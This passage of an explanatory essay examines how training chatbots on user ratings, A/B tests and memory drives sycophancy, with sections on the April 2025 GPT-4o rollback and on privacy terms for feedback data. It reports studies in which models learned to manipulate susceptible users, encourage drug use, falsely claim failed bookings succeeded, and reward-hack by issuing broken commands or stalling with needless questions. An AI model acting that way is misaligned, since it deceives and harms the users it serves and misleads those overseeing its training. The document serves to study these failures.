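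The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher than the old model's. Together, these figures suggest that users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The improvement came mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, Cursor's larger coding model learned to issue broken commands, which spared it negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking needless questions. This reward hacking occurred even though programmers can often see quickly whether a suggestion works, which should make their reactions more trustworthy than a tenant's reaction to a policy argument. The summary also reports modest gains, with users keeping the model's edits 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%.

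*Position* (2026) argues that all deployed systems of this kind should keep learning, because a developer who ignores feedback from use keeps missing improvements. The size of the improvement depends on the signal and the task. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on feedback in users' follow-up messages, including what the user had objected to. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

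### A few susceptible users

A company can't ethically train a chatbot to manipulate people as an experiment, so researchers have used simulated users. The best-known experiment is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round, training moved the chatbot toward replies with very good ratings and away from those with very bad ones. The experiment's main model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, is now old and small.

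The researchers set up four situations in which a bad reply could earn a good rating. A user might want encouragement to take drugs, ask the chatbot to book a ticket when the booking tool was broken, ask whether to try something harmful, or ask a political question that revealed their own view. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and it left out the risks of harmful choices. It had agreed with users' political views fairly often from the start, and training made it endorse even extreme ones.

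At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. That is unrealistic, since many people would give a low rating to a therapist who told them to take drugs. The researchers reran the therapy conversations with a smaller share of susceptible users, down to 2%. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everybody else proper advice. Short descriptions of each user made the two groups easier to tell apart, because they called the susceptible users gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the result held when the descriptions no longer called anyone gullible.

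Williams and colleagues then tried two kinds of fix. First they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

The second fix used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced the harm in several of the situations, though no version of the filter was best in all of them. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and instead talked users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination, which the filter often missed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed much of the damage, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they detected no difference from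 the original model.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They acknowledge that most real people would behave differently, but argue that a small minority who behave this way is enough. There is some evidence that such a minority exists. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings from real users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users tended to favour conversations that a classifier had marked as potentially disempowering, which roughly means that the user risked handing their beliefs, values or decisions over to the model. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

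### When the model can't tell who wants agreement

Williams and colleagues' chatbot could target people because it had clues about who they were, but models often have no such clues. Suppose a quarter of users rate an agreeing reply one point above a balanced one, and the rest rate the two equally. The model starts out giving each reply half the time, and we apply the training rule from earlier with $\beta = 3$. If the model can identify the first group, it will agree with them 95% of the time and with everyone else 50% of the time. If it can't, the agreeing reply has an average lead of a quarter of a point, and the model will agree with everyone 68% of the time.

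Shapira and colleagues derive a similar condition: to a first approximation, training makes a model agree more if replies that endorse the user's belief have a higher average reward than replies that don't. In their computational experiments, these reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the two cases in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to talk to simulated users with personal problems, using each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from zero to 50%, then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster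 in half of these posts.

The original model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters, meaning it told them they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this figure, but each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The model also cleared more of the posters who weren't at fault, so it had become more lenient with both groups while still distinguishing them as well as before.

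Training made the model more likely to clear at-fault posters of blame, even when they asked to be told directly if they were wrong. The share it cleared rose by 11 percentage points with that request and 13 without it.

When the model could see each user's goal during training, it learned to clear at least 96% of the people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault. It also became stricter than the original model with at-fault people who had other goals. So Zhang and colleagues reproduced the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues had found, and showed that it depends on what the model can observe.

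The tenant in the rent example reveals her opinion to the model, but often not what she wants from the conversation. She may want reassurance, or she may want to find the weaknesses in her argument before she speaks at a council meeting. A model trained on the reactions of a mix of users could learn to reassure her in both cases. It could also learn to reassure a landlord who holds the opposite view.

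Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotional reward with a general rating of the conversation from a model that had no information about what the user wanted. The effect was somewhat smaller but still clear, perhaps because users' satisfaction showed in the messages the model rated. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy again showed little or no change.

All of this training used simulated users and small models, and Zhang and colleagues tested only judgements about personal conflicts. They also compared six published empathy-trained models with the original models from which each was built. Five of the six were more likely than their originals to clear at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, and one cleared 64% of these posters, compared with 30% for its original. The empathy-trained models also differed from the originals in their training data and methods, so the mix of users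 may not be the cause.

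## The April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two explanations and several employees talked to reporters.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and published few details. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that over the weekend users complained about the chatbot's excessive enthusiasm and posted examples. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which was more worrying than flattery.

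Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which was the quickest way to make the model less sycophantic. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

### What changed in training

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second explanation, on 2 May, was more specific. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory, newer data and other adjustments. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

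Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one even if nobody changes what the old one measures. In an invented example, the primary reward puts a balanced reply half a point ahead of an agreeing one, while the thumbs reward puts the agreeing reply one point ahead. With the ideal training rule from earlier, $\beta = 3$, and a model that starts out giving the two replies equally often, the primary reward alone would produce the agreeing reply 18% of the time. That rises to 46% if the thumbs reward gets 30% of the total weight, and to 57% if it gets 40%. Meta published the weights it put on hearts, but OpenAI did not give its weights for thumbs in either of its two statements.

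OpenAI could have tested which changes mattered with an ablation, which means training versions of the update that each leave out one change and comparing how sycophantic they are. It published no ablations, and it called its explanation an early assessment in which each change "may have played a part". The timing is good evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs reward contributed, because other things changed that week too.

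Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times. They report that teams at OpenAI examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But they also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the March version was one of them.

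If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the March version. But OpenAI said in its first statement that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so the April reward may have added to an older use of the same data.

Evidence from other companies' data makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but incomplete. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare replies from two models. The winning reply was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. People often preferred agreement when it was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim. The preference for agreement was much larger, at 23 percentage points, when users made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, which fits a model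 that gave bad personal advice. However, choosing between two replies is different from giving one a thumbs-up, and the researchers didn't train a model on the votes.

They also showed that sycophancy can rise without any user reactions. They trained a small model on scores from an AI judge, which followed written criteria for 20 values picked as likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Under the criteria for social harmony, which another model wrote, the judge was to reward avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained toward the opposite values. The difference is small, but it means that a rise in sycophancy doesn't prove that user ratings caused it.

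### The decision to release

OpenAI made many versions of the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried them on some users in an A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway. The company has confirmed the main point, that it launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

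The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In the first account, the testers had only a vague unease to set against the figures, while in the second they had correctly identified the problem. Either way, OpenAI's launch process included no sycophancy test that could have settled the argument, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

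Users liked HH in the A/B test and then complained loudly about it, but people who complain in public are a small and unusual group, much like the people who leave ratings. A user who enjoys being called brilliant in a private chat has little reason to post about it. In a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Mint Mumbai, a person who worked on the model described the rise in daily users that came with relying on user feedback as a "wow" bump. The A/B test may have measured most users' reactions correctly, but OpenAI mistakenly treated those reactions as a measure of whether the replies were good for users.

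### Choosing releases without training on reactions

HH was trained on thumbs ratings and also won a test that counted user reactions, so the incident doesn't show how much the test contributed. A hypothetical example can isolate the effect of choosing releases by such tests.

Suppose a developer trains five versions of a chatbot without any user data. The versions are identical except that, by accident, they take the user's side on contested questions 50%, 54%, 58%, 62% and 66% of the time. Users give a thumbs-up to 12 in every 1,000 replies that take their side and 10 in every 1,000 that don't. The five versions get between 11.0 and 11.3 thumbs-up per 1,000 replies, and in a large enough test the most agreeable one wins. The developer builds its next five versions from the winner. If these vary around it in the same way, the next release takes the user's side 74% of the time and the one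 after that 82%.

Real candidates also differ in accuracy, speed and style, so the most agreeable one won't always win. If candidates vary roughly along a bell curve, the expected rise in agreement with each release is

$$c_n \times \rho \times s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of agreement among the candidates and $\rho$ is the correlation between a candidate's agreement and its score in the user test. The number $c_n$ is how far the best of $n$ candidates lies above the average, in standard deviations, and is about 1.16 for five candidates. With $s$ at 5 percentage points and $\rho$ at 0.5, each release adds about 2.9 points. Five releases, as many as GPT-4o had in roughly its first year, would add about 15.

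If users' reactions are unrelated to agreement, $\rho$ is zero and there is no drift. A deployer can find out whether this is the case only by measuring agreement in each candidate model, which OpenAI was not yet doing as part of its launches. Its earlier tests of intelligence and safety wouldn't have prevented the drift, since an intelligent model that refuses dangerous requests can still side with the user.

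### Memory as a loop of its own

A chatbot's memory can create a feedback loop without retraining or a new release. Suppose the software saves a note that the tenant supports the rent limit, and the note makes the next reply favor her view. She responds warmly, so the software saves a second note that she feels strongly about rents. After a few weeks, she gets more agreeable answers than a new user would. Restoring an older model, as OpenAI did, wouldn't by itself delete the notes.

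OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but had not been shown to do so overall, and it gave no figures. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides some. In the study, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for two weeks, asking it an average of about 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

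Each model answered with no information about the student, with the student's past conversations, or with a memory profile that software had extracted from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
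| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply and the conversations didn't. Unrelated conversations with nothing about the student also made three of the models 5 to 15 points more sycophantic, so some of the effect may come from having any long text before the question.

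The students also rated two models' explanations of political topics. Past conversations made these explanations closer to a student's own views only if the model could infer those views. When it inferred them very accurately, the rating was a quarter to a half of a point higher on a four-point scale than when it made no guess. The tenant, for example, might get an account of housing policy that presents the whole subject from her side without ever saying she is right.

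Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar test on 14 models with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, and the profile's effect was weaker when a long conversation came between it and the question. Jain and colleagues had found that unrelated text increased agreement in some models, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

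The way memory software writes its notes also seems to affect sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic with the three memory systems it tested than when they were simply given the earlier chats. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes. Including the chatbot's messages in that step reduced sycophancy, perhaps because notes taken only from the user's messages record the user's claims without the chatbot's objections.

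Whether personalisation makes a model give in depends on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that personalisation generally made them more emotionally validating. It also made models more likely to challenge the user's assumptions when their role was to give advice, but more likely to abandon their positions when they acted as social peers. A chatbot that behaves like a friend may therefore be more likely to give in to users than one that behaves like an adviser.

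These experiments make it likely that memory increases agreement in many models unless developers work against it. They don't show how often this happens in ChatGPT, because commercial memory systems may work differently from the ones the researchers built. Jain et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. used fixed profiles, so they tested how notes change replies but not whether those replies make later notes more one-sided.

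### Effects on users

The sycophantic update was public for about five days, and nobody measured users' opinions before and after they used it. The incident is therefore evidence about the first four links of the feedback loop, but not about the fifth, which is whether the new model changed what people thought. OpenAI also did not say in its statements whether it used that weekend's ratings in later training, which would have started a second cycle of the loop.

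Some signs suggest that agreeable versions of ChatGPT changed individual people's beliefs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. It told one corporate recruiter that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. These cases aren't specific to the April update, and reporters can't know how the same people would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot. They also involve personal delusions, which are poor evidence about whether ordinary political and moral opinions become more alike or more entrenched across a population.

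### What OpenAI did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among personalities. However, long-term satisfaction is still an agreement signal, because people can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that keeps telling them they are right.

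The clearest follow-up came in August, when OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety tests, said the company had scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had not used A/B tests to measure sycophancy in April.

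These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the measure and, in the section on sycophancy, doesn't report how common such replies were before or after. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the later GPT 5.1 still found no fault with 41% of people whom Reddit readers had blamed. That rate was far below GPT 4.1 Mini's, but above those of the Claude and Gemini models when none of them had any context.

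OpenAI also continued to use user reactions in training. GPT-5 included a router, software that decides which of several models answers a question, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as which replies users preferred and when they switched models. A preference for agreeable answers could in principle affect which model users get, even if the models themselves don't change. OpenAI also trained the router on measured correctness, which would reduce this effect.

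Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly". Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a later memo, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

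Meanwhile, the company's published tests moved toward mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model, followed the next month. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance fell from 98.6% to 94.5%. OpenAI released the model despite this small decline and continued to investigate.

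OpenAI had also looked for harmful replies during GPT-5.1's A/B tests, but warned that such replies were too rare to measure precisely. Suppose each version of a model gets 100,000 conversations, and about 100 go badly with the old version and 120 with the new one. The difference would be only 1.4 standard errors, so the deployer could easily attribute it to chance. The same test could detect a much smaller percentage change in something common, such as whether people come back the next day. A/B tests therefore tend to measure what users like more precisely than they measure rare harm.

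OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model in long conversations with simulated users who responded to what it wrote. Such conversations are closer to how a sycophantic exchange develops than a single question and answer. But neither this card's safety sections nor the GPT-5.1 addendum includes a sycophancy score like the one for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for deception and mental health, but none for sycophancy in its sections on safety, health and alignment. OpenAI may still run the test internally or under another name. Without a regularly published score, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement of August 2025 has lasted.

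In September 2026 OpenAI reportedly cancelled a launch because of a model's behaviour. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal testing. It is easier to stop a release for such behaviour than for flattery, because users may already have rewarded flattery in an A/B test.

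## What users consent to when they react to a reply

Someone who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up usually just wants to say they liked it. At several large chatbot companies, the click can also allow the company to train its models on the whole conversation, even if the user has turned training off. The companies' terms cover the second link in the feedback loop, the recording of reactions, and what a company may do with the record afterwards. These terms are promises, and outsiders can't easily check how much of what they permit a company actually does.

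### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves

By default, OpenAI trains its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users can opt out of training on their new conversations through ChatGPT's settings or a privacy portal. They can also use Temporary Chat, which keeps a conversation out of training, history and memory.

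If a user who has opted out of training gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". The same rule appears in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

Suppose a tenant has opted out of letting OpenAI train on her ChatGPT conversations. She spends an hour telling ChatGPT about her landlord, her late payments and the illness that caused them, then gives a thumbs-up to the letter it drafts to her councillor. Although she rated only the letter, OpenAI may now train on the whole conversation, including what she said about her illness.

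Even people who rarely rate replies can release whole conversations when they do. If a user has 500 conversations a year with ten replies each, and rates one reply in a thousand at random, she will release about five conversations. The chance that she releases none is less than 1%.

OpenAI keeps ordinary conversations until the user deletes them, and then removes them within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. It also makes an exception for data it has already de-identified and separated from the account for training. A user who regrets a rating might therefore delete the conversation too late to remove it from the training data.

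Anthropic normally keeps a conversation in its back-end systems for 30 days if the user has turned training off, and for up to five years if training is on. But according to the December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if the user rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID and doesn't combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. It may use the feedback to train models, conduct research and study user behaviour, and the page lists no exception for people who have turned training off.

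OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API unless they opt in. Anthropic sets a similar default for its commercial products, but it can still train on a conversation if an employee clicks thumbs up or down. The owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by removing the rating buttons for the whole organisation, while someone with a personal account has to avoid clicking them.

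### Two studies of the fine print

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the terms of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents, including privacy policies, help pages and notices linked from the chatbots, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Team members labelled each passage by hand, using a scheme based mainly on California's privacy law, and a colleague checked the labels.

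The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention the practice, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Meta's documents described no clear way to opt out. In nearly every case, the main privacy policy left out information that the researchers found only on another page.

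The researchers also checked whether companies said they trained on feedback. Anthropic and Google clearly said they did, while the researchers found the other four companies silent or ambiguous. One of the four was OpenAI, which now states its feedback exception plainly. OpenAI may have clarified its wording since then, or the researchers may have missed the rule while working through six of its documents. Either way, few ordinary users are likely to have known about it.

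*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) examines five chatbots, using their documents and screenshots collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. It does not attempt to audit the companies' internal practices. The table combines its findings on training with OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms.

| Chatbot | Training on personal accounts | Ways to opt out | Effect of a rating after an opt-out |
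|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Settings, privacy portal or Temporary Chat | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Gemini | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning off "Keep Activity", or a temporary chat | Google's promise not to train covers only users who give no feedback |
| Claude | On by default since September 2025 | "Help Improve Claude" switch or incognito chat | Anthropic may store the whole conversation for up to five years and train on it |
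| Grok | On by default | Privacy settings or Private Chat | X and xAI may train on the conversation |
| DeepSeek | Permitted by the company's policy | Mentioned in the policy, but hard to locate | Not described |

Christakis names two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that let a rating override an opt-out. In a shorter article, *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, he adds that they don't warn the user when this happens. Google's and Anthropic's terms seem to permit much the same thing in different words.

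Opting out of training can also mean losing access to future chats. OpenAI lets people turn off training and keep their chat history, but Google generally stops saving chats when someone turns off "Keep Activity". A tenant who wants to return to last week's conversation about her lease therefore has a reason to leave training on. Christakis found that X's terms conflict with its privacy setting. The setting lets users refuse training, but the terms that took effect in January 2026 give the company a licence to use prompts and replies for any purpose.

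There is little research on what users think happens to their chats. Christakis found no large representative survey, but he cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. He also cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which fewer than 29% accepted the use of health information for training. These results make it hard to argue that most users know the terms and are content with them.

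### A verdict on a reply, or permission to use a conversation

Critics of these terms argue that users who give a thumbs-up are only judging the reply and haven't agreed to anything else, including having the conversation recorded.

The companies can answer that feedback is optional and that their terms disclose how they use it. Someone who rates a reply may also want the company to learn from the rating. This answer is reasonable for the rated reply but less convincing for the messages the user wasn't judging.

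A company needs some of the surrounding conversation to interpret a rating. "Yes, because of the second point" could be excellent or useless, depending on what came before it. Meta's heart data, described earlier, included up to ten turns of conversation for this reason. But ten turns may be a small part of a long conversation, and nothing the user writes after the rated reply could have influenced the rating. A narrower rule could cover only the rated reply and a few earlier turns.

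In Europe, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests rather than consent to train its models. This legal ground in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use personal data without asking permission if its reasons outweigh the effects on the people concerned. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that mentioned the GDPR took the same approach. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a thumbs-up from someone who has refused training would probably not meet that standard.

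In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on how the legitimate interests ground applies to AI models. The company must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people whose data it uses. The law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* stresses that a company can't rely on this ground by default and must pass all three steps.

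The feedback exception looks vulnerable on the second and third steps, necessity and balancing. Taking the whole conversation is hard to justify as necessary if a few turns would do. On balancing, the EDPB (2024) gives weight to what people can reasonably expect, and someone who has turned training off expects no training. The opinion also suggests measures that can tip the balance in a company's favour. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, one of these is an unconditional opt-out from the outset. An opt-out that can be undone by clicking a feedback button doesn't seem unconditional, though OpenAI could reply that users are free not to click it.

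Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company must also specify why it is collecting personal data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. "Improving the service" is broad enough to cover nearly anything. Christakis lists several activities that companies put under this label, including training new models, reinforcement learning, building safety classifiers and analysing how people use the product. A user might accept safety work and refuse the rest, but she can't express that with a single switch and a thumbs rating.

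### Political opinions in the record

When the tenant gives a thumbs-up to a reply supporting rent limits, she may reveal a political opinion. The GDPR puts political opinions in a special category with health, religion and sexual orientation. A company generally can't use such data unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions.

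A single thumbs-up is weak evidence of a user's politics because it is a judgement about a reply. A landlord might approve of a well-made case for a rent limit and still oppose the limit. Repeated ratings reveal more. Suppose supporters and opponents of the limit are equally common, and supporters are three times as likely to give a thumbs-up to a reply that favours it. After one such rating, the chance that the user is a supporter is 75%. After three, if the ratings are independent, it is 96%.

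The law may also apply to inaccurate inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the special protection also covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact. That case concerned partners' names, which could disclose a person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it.

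Anthropic's promise not to combine a rated conversation with the user's other conversations protects users by preventing the company from building a profile from their ratings. It doesn't remove what the tenant wrote in the rated conversation, which may include her opinion of the limit and, in the draft letter, her name and address. King and colleagues found that only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, before training.

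A strict reading of these rulings would make almost every large collection of chats special-category data, since people often discuss health and politics with chatbots. Companies would then need explicit consent or another exception for most of their training data. Regulators have looked for a compromise, which is now part of the negotiations over changes to the GDPR.

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, gives the tenant less protection on this point. King and colleagues' list of the information it treats as sensitive includes health, religious or philosophical beliefs and union membership, but not political opinions. Her view of rent limits would therefore probably count as ordinary personal information.

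The act gives Californians the right to know what data a company has collected about them, to correct or delete it, and to limit the use of sensitive information. They can also opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, but a company can train its own chatbot on their ratings without selling or sharing anything. The act also includes purpose limitation, but King and colleagues expect regulators to find it hard to enforce against companies whose products depend on using as much data as possible.

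The United States has no general federal privacy law. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that uses what people tell it in private to keep them talking or change their minds, and reports that few rules directly govern such a chatbot. American users therefore depend heavily on what each company promises.

### Experiments that users don't know about

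Deployers also use reactions to compare versions of a chatbot, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 release. A person in an A/B test usually can't tell that they are in one, which version they have, or what the company is measuring. If the test compares a more agreeable model with a less agreeable one, some people will get more flattering advice about their marriages or finances because the company randomly assigned them to the more agreeable model.

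Opting out of training doesn't remove a user from tests that compare versions of a model. OpenAI promises people who opt out that it won't train models on their new conversations, but its Europe policy separately permits it to use records of how people use the service, including when they submit feedback, to improve its products and conduct research. A user could refuse training, never rate a reply, and still help a flattering version win a test by coming back the next day.

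The best-known dispute over this kind of testing concerns Facebook. For one week in January 2012, the company changed how many emotional posts appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, others saw fewer with negative words, and comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014.

People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts. The opposite happened when Facebook removed negative posts. The effects were tiny, about one word in a thousand or less. They are evidence that a platform can change what people write by changing what they read, but word counts are a crude measure of how people felt.

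The study caused an outcry because the participants hadn't known about it. The researchers argued that people had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they joined. Forbes then reported that Facebook had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. The journal noted in an editorial expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. It also noted that, as a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the federal rules for research on people.

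OpenAI and Anthropic both mention research in their terms, which deals with the narrow problem of terms that leave it out. But for consent to a particular test, they still depend on users having accepted a general document, possibly years earlier.

Defenders of A/B tests reply that product testing is ordinary. Facebook was always choosing which posts to show, and a chatbot company has to give its users some version of the model. If the company couldn't test a new version on a few people, it might release that version to everybody without knowing its effects. Defenders therefore consider a random test safer than an untested release and no more intrusive.

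This is a strong argument for testing, but only if the test measures something users would care about. Facebook measured changes in its users' language, so it could at least detect one kind of harm. If a company tests a chatbot by counting only ratings and return visits, it could expose thousands of people to a more flattering version and record the result as a success. What the company varies also matters. Few people would mind a secret test of two typefaces, but more might object to one that varies how readily a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel.

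### What one person's opt-out can't do

If the tenant uses only Temporary Chat and never rates a reply, her conversations stay out of training, but the model that answers her was still trained on other users' reactions. If those users rewarded agreement, the model will be agreeable with her too. Opt-outs protect users' privacy but were never designed to let them choose how the model behaves.

Opt-outs can also change whose approval counts. Suppose 10,000 people rate replies, and half prefer balanced replies while half prefer replies that agree with them. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second opt out and their ratings are removed from the data, the company is left with 3,500 votes for balance and 4,500 for agreement. A reward model fitted to these votes would score the agreeing reply 0.25 points higher, which, as in an earlier example, is enough to raise a model's rate of agreement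 from 50% to 68%. The higher opt-out rate in the first group would therefore make the model more agreeable for everyone, including the people who opted out.

I chose those rates to make the effect visible, and nobody knows whether people who opt out prefer balanced replies. King and colleagues also point out that most people never change a default setting. If only 6% of the first group and 2% of the second opted out, the model would agree 53% of the time.

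Business terms keep many more people's reactions out of training, because companies usually don't train on business customers' data. King and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system in which businesses get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it. Reactions from personal accounts therefore have more influence on models that offices also use. For example, the reactions of people asking a chatbot about their relationships may influence how it answers an accountant at work.

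Individual privacy settings can't change a company's overall decisions about its model, so any remedy for the effects of pooled ratings has to apply to those decisions. One could argue that nobody has a right to decide how a company builds a product for other people, just as a newspaper reader can't stop an editor from following other readers' tastes. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot, because a reader can see that a newspaper has a slant and buy a different one, while a chatbot user would have trouble finding out that the model has become more agreeable. Companies seldom publish how much weight they give to ratings.

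### The EU's plan to rewrite the rules

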